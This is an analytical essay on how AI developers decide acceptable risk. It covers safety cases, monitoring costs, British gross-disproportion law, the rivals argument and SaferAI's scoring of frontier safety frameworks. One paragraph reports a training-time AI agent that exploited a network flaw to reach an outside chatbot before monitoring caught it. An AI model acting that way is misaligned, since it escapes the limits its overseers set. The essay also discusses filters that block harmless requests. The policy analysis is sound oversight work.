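The EU Code has the most demanding written requirements, but the company still chooses its own criteria. OpenAI's example of a safety margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule out that it has. This is cautious, but it doesn't specify how large the margin is. A bridge built with a safety factor of two should hold twice the expected load, whereas moving a model up one tier adds an unknown amount of protection, because tiers have no fixed width.

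OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions comes true, an auditor who doesn't know how anyone weighed the original evidence can still ask OpenAI to reopen the decision.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so anyone writing a safety case first has to know what risk would be unacceptable.

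For Kestrel, the main claim might be that vetted access keeps added damage below $150 million a year. Supporting it would require estimating how many criminals want to use the model and showing that vetting keeps out three-quarters of them. A reviewer could challenge either step with evidence. But the choice of $150 million as the limit has to be justified outside this argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

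OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The news report doesn't give a level of risk that would fall short.

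It does give figures for individual safeguards. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In an incident on 20 September, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI halted the job about two and a half hours after that. An auditor can verify such times, but would have to estimate how much harm a model could do in the interval to convert them into a measure of risk.

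### What a fifth more computing costs

OpenAI's new monitoring is one of the few safeguards whose overhead a leading company has quantified. It checks signals inside the model at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it increases computing by roughly 20% and that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on its more capable models.

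Constantin describes the cost as a fifth of the machine. If the 20% comes on top of the original job, though, monitoring takes 20 parts out of 120, which is a sixth. What that means in practice depends on how the company absorbs it. For an invented training run that would otherwise take 60 days and cost $500 million:

| What the company holds fixed | Effect of the overhead |
|---|---|
| machines and amount of training | 72 days instead of 60 |
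| deadline and amount of training | $600 million instead of $500 million |
| machines and deadline | 17% less training |

So the same percentage can translate into a loss of days, dollars or capability. A company that has plenty of money but worries about its rivals would mind the twelve days far more than the $100 million.

These costs can't be compared with the benefit of monitoring until someone estimates how much harm it prevents. The US transport department values preventing a death at $14.2 million. At that value, monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of a $500 million run, or $100 million, pays for itself if it prevents about seven expected deaths, $100 million of damage, or an equivalent mix of the two. For a $50 million run, the same 20% is only $10 million, so monitoring would pay for itself by preventing less than one expected death. The percentage overhead alone is therefore not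 enough to judge whether a safeguard is expensive for what it does.

Safeguards also burden honest users. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works to reduce false positives, meaning harmless requests that its filters block. Even an accurate filter can block many harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

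Most of those users lose a minute or two. But if the filter blocks a security engineer's scan, a hospital might remain open to attack. The safeguard would then contribute to the same kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law's rule for how much to spend on safeguards goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that the employer had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The employer could leave the risk in place only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the burden of prevention far outweighing the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators interpret in the same way.

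Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safeguard when its benefits exceed its costs. The British rule can require a safeguard even when its costs exceed its benefits, as long as they don't grossly exceed them. The law sets no fixed ratio of costs to benefits, but at the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s, the nuclear inspectorate suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones.

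To see the difference, take a filter that keeps Kestrel away from hospital networks and prevents two deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, the benefit is $28.4 million a year. Whether the company should buy the filter depends on its yearly cost and on the rule:

| Yearly cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Cost-benefit analysis | Gross disproportion, factor 2 | Gross disproportion, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
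| $20 million | 0.7 | buy | buy | buy |
| $50 million | 1.8 | don't buy | buy | buy |
| $100 million | 3.5 | don't buy | don't buy | buy |
| $400 million | 14 | don't buy | don't buy | don't buy |

With a fixed factor, the British rule is cost-benefit analysis with a higher price for a death ($28.4 million at a factor of 2 and $142 million at a factor of 10). It therefore also needs an exchange rate.

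In practice, the rule also differs from cost-benefit analysis because the factor rises with the risk and whoever creates the danger bears the burden of proof. That burden matters a great deal when estimates are poor. If the filter might prevent anywhere from 0.02 to 20 deaths a year, the most the company should pay at a factor of 2 is between $0.6 million and $570 million. An executive using cost-benefit analysis could pick a low estimate and decline, but the British rule requires the company to buy the filter unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

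Some risks are also too high to accept, whatever it would cost to reduce them. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets this limit at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers risks below one in a million broadly acceptable. These limits would be very loose for AI because they apply to each person. If AI killed 300 people a year across the United States, the average resident's yearly risk would be below one in a million.

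The regulator has a separate criterion for large accidents. It considers the risk from a single industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses almost the same number of casualties but gives no probability. Lawmakers could add one, but they would also have to decide whether it applied to a model, a company or the whole industry.

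### Benefits in their own units

Cost-benefit analysis can settle whether to buy a filter. Anthropic's test is broader, because it also counts the good that the model does. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives some examples:

- Cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software.
- The World Health Organization's Africa office cut the time it needs to write a report on an Ebola outbreak from as much as a day to under an hour.
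- Clinic dashboards built with Claude in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

Flaws, hours and cases have no common unit, and none of them is itself an outcome, such as a life saved. The flaws are probably the easiest to compare with a risk. If 1% of them would each have led to an attack costing $5 million, finding them prevented $1.65 billion of damage. If only one in 10,000 would have, finding them prevented $16.5 million. Anthropic's benefit could therefore be larger or smaller than Kestrel's residual $100 million, because nobody has measured what share of the flaws would have led to attacks.

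The benefits and the risks also go to different people. A company's customers and shareholders receive much of the benefit, while a pandemic or a blackout can harm anyone. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A public statement about the company's risk-taking had appeared the day before and had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That newsletter is not a neutral source, since its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, but the conflict of interest is real regardless. An executive who tries to count only benefits to the world may still be swayed by benefits to the company, and outsiders will find this hard to detect if a report gives no weights.

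### If rivals will proceed anyway

Benefits also come into an argument for accepting more risk than a company would otherwise tolerate. Anthropic gives it as the main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026:

1. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, not just one.
2. If a careful developer paused, others might go ahead with weaker safeguards.
3. The careful developer would then lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
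4. So a pause by one company could leave the world less safe.

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic thought that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, so it did not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another company has released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must first find that doing so doesn't "meaningfully increase" overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind likewise warned in version 2 of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

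Recent events partly test the second premise, which is about what rivals would do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These cases show that leading companies can stop for a while without an agreement, but they don't show what would happen in a year-long pause. A company that holds back a release can also still do research with the model.

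The argument also depends on what happens if both companies stop. This invented table gives the yearly risk of a catastrophe for the world with two leading developers:

| | Rival stops | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer stops** | 1% | 4% |
| **Careful developer proceeds** | 4% | 3.7% |

If the rival is certain to proceed, the careful developer lowers the risk from 4% to 3.7% by joining in, because its safety research outweighs the danger it adds. Anthropic's conclusion then follows. But if stopping has a chance *q* of persuading the rival to stop too, the risk after stopping is

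*q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 4%

This is below 3.7% whenever *q* is more than 10%. A developer using the argument therefore needs to be at least 90% sure that its restraint would not influence anyone, including governments. The developer could be less sure if the benefit from safety research were larger.

The table also shows that if both companies cared only about the total risk, each would want to stop as long as it was confident that the other would, so they would need reassurance more than punishment. Anthropic's policy includes a commitment of this type. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety, it will match their risk reduction, delaying development if necessary. A company that also cares about profit or being first might gain by continuing after the other stops, so reassurance may not be enough.

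Another weakness is that a company can easily apply the argument to risks but not to benefits. If Kestrel adds little risk because criminals could use a rival's model, it may also add little benefit, because defenders could use the rival's model too. A fair comparison needs the same baseline for both. Suppose Kestrel's release would do $500 million of good and $400 million of harm in a world without similar models, but only $20 million of good and $30 million of harm in a world that already has them. A company that compares the $500 million with the $30 million would strongly favor release, even though release would do $10 million more harm than good in a world that already has similar models.

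### No limit on the total

Critics of the rivals argument worry most about what happens when every company uses it. The argument compares the risk with and without one company's model, so a high total risk is never a reason to hold the model back. In the table above, it supports proceeding because 3.7% is less than 4%, and it would also support proceeding if the figures were 37% and 40%. Even if a company is right each time that its own participation helps, no company has any reason to stop.

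OpenAI's clause doesn't prevent this, because a company that only has to be more protective than a careless rival can lower its safeguards as the rival does. If the rival blocks 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 99% to 41% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would probably rule out such a large cut, but "meaningfully" doesn't specify how much added risk is too much, and several small cuts might be allowed where one large cut would not.

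Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get governments to act. These requirements would make the decision visible, but the policy sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop.

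Anthropic's framework does have one commitment that could constrain the company. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where research is heading. But the commitment also requires clear evidence about competitors' secret work, which a company can seldom get, so it would rarely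 apply in a close race.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real but object to parts of the solution. Anthropic used to imply that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund think dropping this implied commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a published report admitting to high risk won't cause the alarm that a pause would. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency.

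Williams and Freund are still fairly positive overall, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, and the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Keeping both the pause commitment and that exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

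That is a reasonable defence of what one company should publish, but there is still no limit on total risk, and no single company can enforce one. OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. If governments agreed on a maximum total risk, a developer could still argue that its model was safer than a rival's, but only to claim a larger share of that fixed total.

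### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) gives the broadest picture of how specific the companies' commitments are. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

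Of the twelve companies, Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
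| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Even when the companies' best practices are combined, their frameworks are weakest in the area that includes setting a limit on risk. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to express the maximum risk it would accept as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining this risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

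The median governance score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who could veto a release. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry over time.

The assessors scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They also checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. A company can offset a missing risk limit with good governance in the overall score, so the separate scores are more useful for comparing acceptance criteria. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its 34% score applies to a version no longer in force.

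### The case for judgement

A company could respond to such criticism by adopting a formula, such as a maximum expected harm per year, but the inputs are often so uncertain that the result depends mainly on who supplied them. A formula can also leave out whatever its designers didn't foresee, while an experienced committee may notice that a test was badly designed or that a model behaved strangely during it. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid.

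Williams and Freund report Anthropic's concern that its old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A strict numerical limit could similarly tempt developers to underestimate risk.

But expert judgement has a discouraging record in other fields. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study, and later research has mostly agreed. AI companies can't apply this result directly, because those formulas were based on many past cases with known outcomes, and there are hardly any AI catastrophes to learn from. Still, the result suggests that experience alone is a weak reason to trust a committee, particularly one that gets little feedback on its mistakes.

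### The case against unstated weights

The stronger objection to unaided judgement is that nobody can check it. Suppose OpenAI's advisory group approves one model and rejects another. An outsider can't know whether the group gave more weight to deaths in the second case, trusted the safeguards less or was influenced by a rival's launch. The group can't be sure either that it applied the same standard twice.

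Weights also depend partly on values, and safety researchers have no special authority on those. The public has a claim to help decide how many honest users a company may refuse to prevent one attack, or how much damage it may impose on strangers for the sake of medical research. The business committee of the UK House of Commons took up the definition of acceptable risk in its November 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*. A legislature has a better claim than a company to decide how much harm a filter may let through, though it is poorly placed to judge whether a particular filter works.

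A company could state its weights without letting a formula decide. It could publish the range of exchange rates it considers defensible, calculate what each end implies, and let the committee depart from the result if it explains why. Kestrel's hospital filter costs $50 million a year and is estimated to prevent two deaths a year, so any value above $25 million per death favours buying it. A committee that declines would have to argue for a lower value, dispute the estimate or give another reason, and a reviewer could examine its argument.

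A company that can't agree on a range could find out what weights its committee already uses. Staff could ask the members which of thirty hypothetical models they would approve, varying the expected deaths, damage, benefits and behaviour of rivals, then look for weights that reproduce the answers. If the members approve a model with five expected deaths and reject an otherwise identical one with three, at least one answer is a mistake, and they can correct it before they have to decide on a real model.
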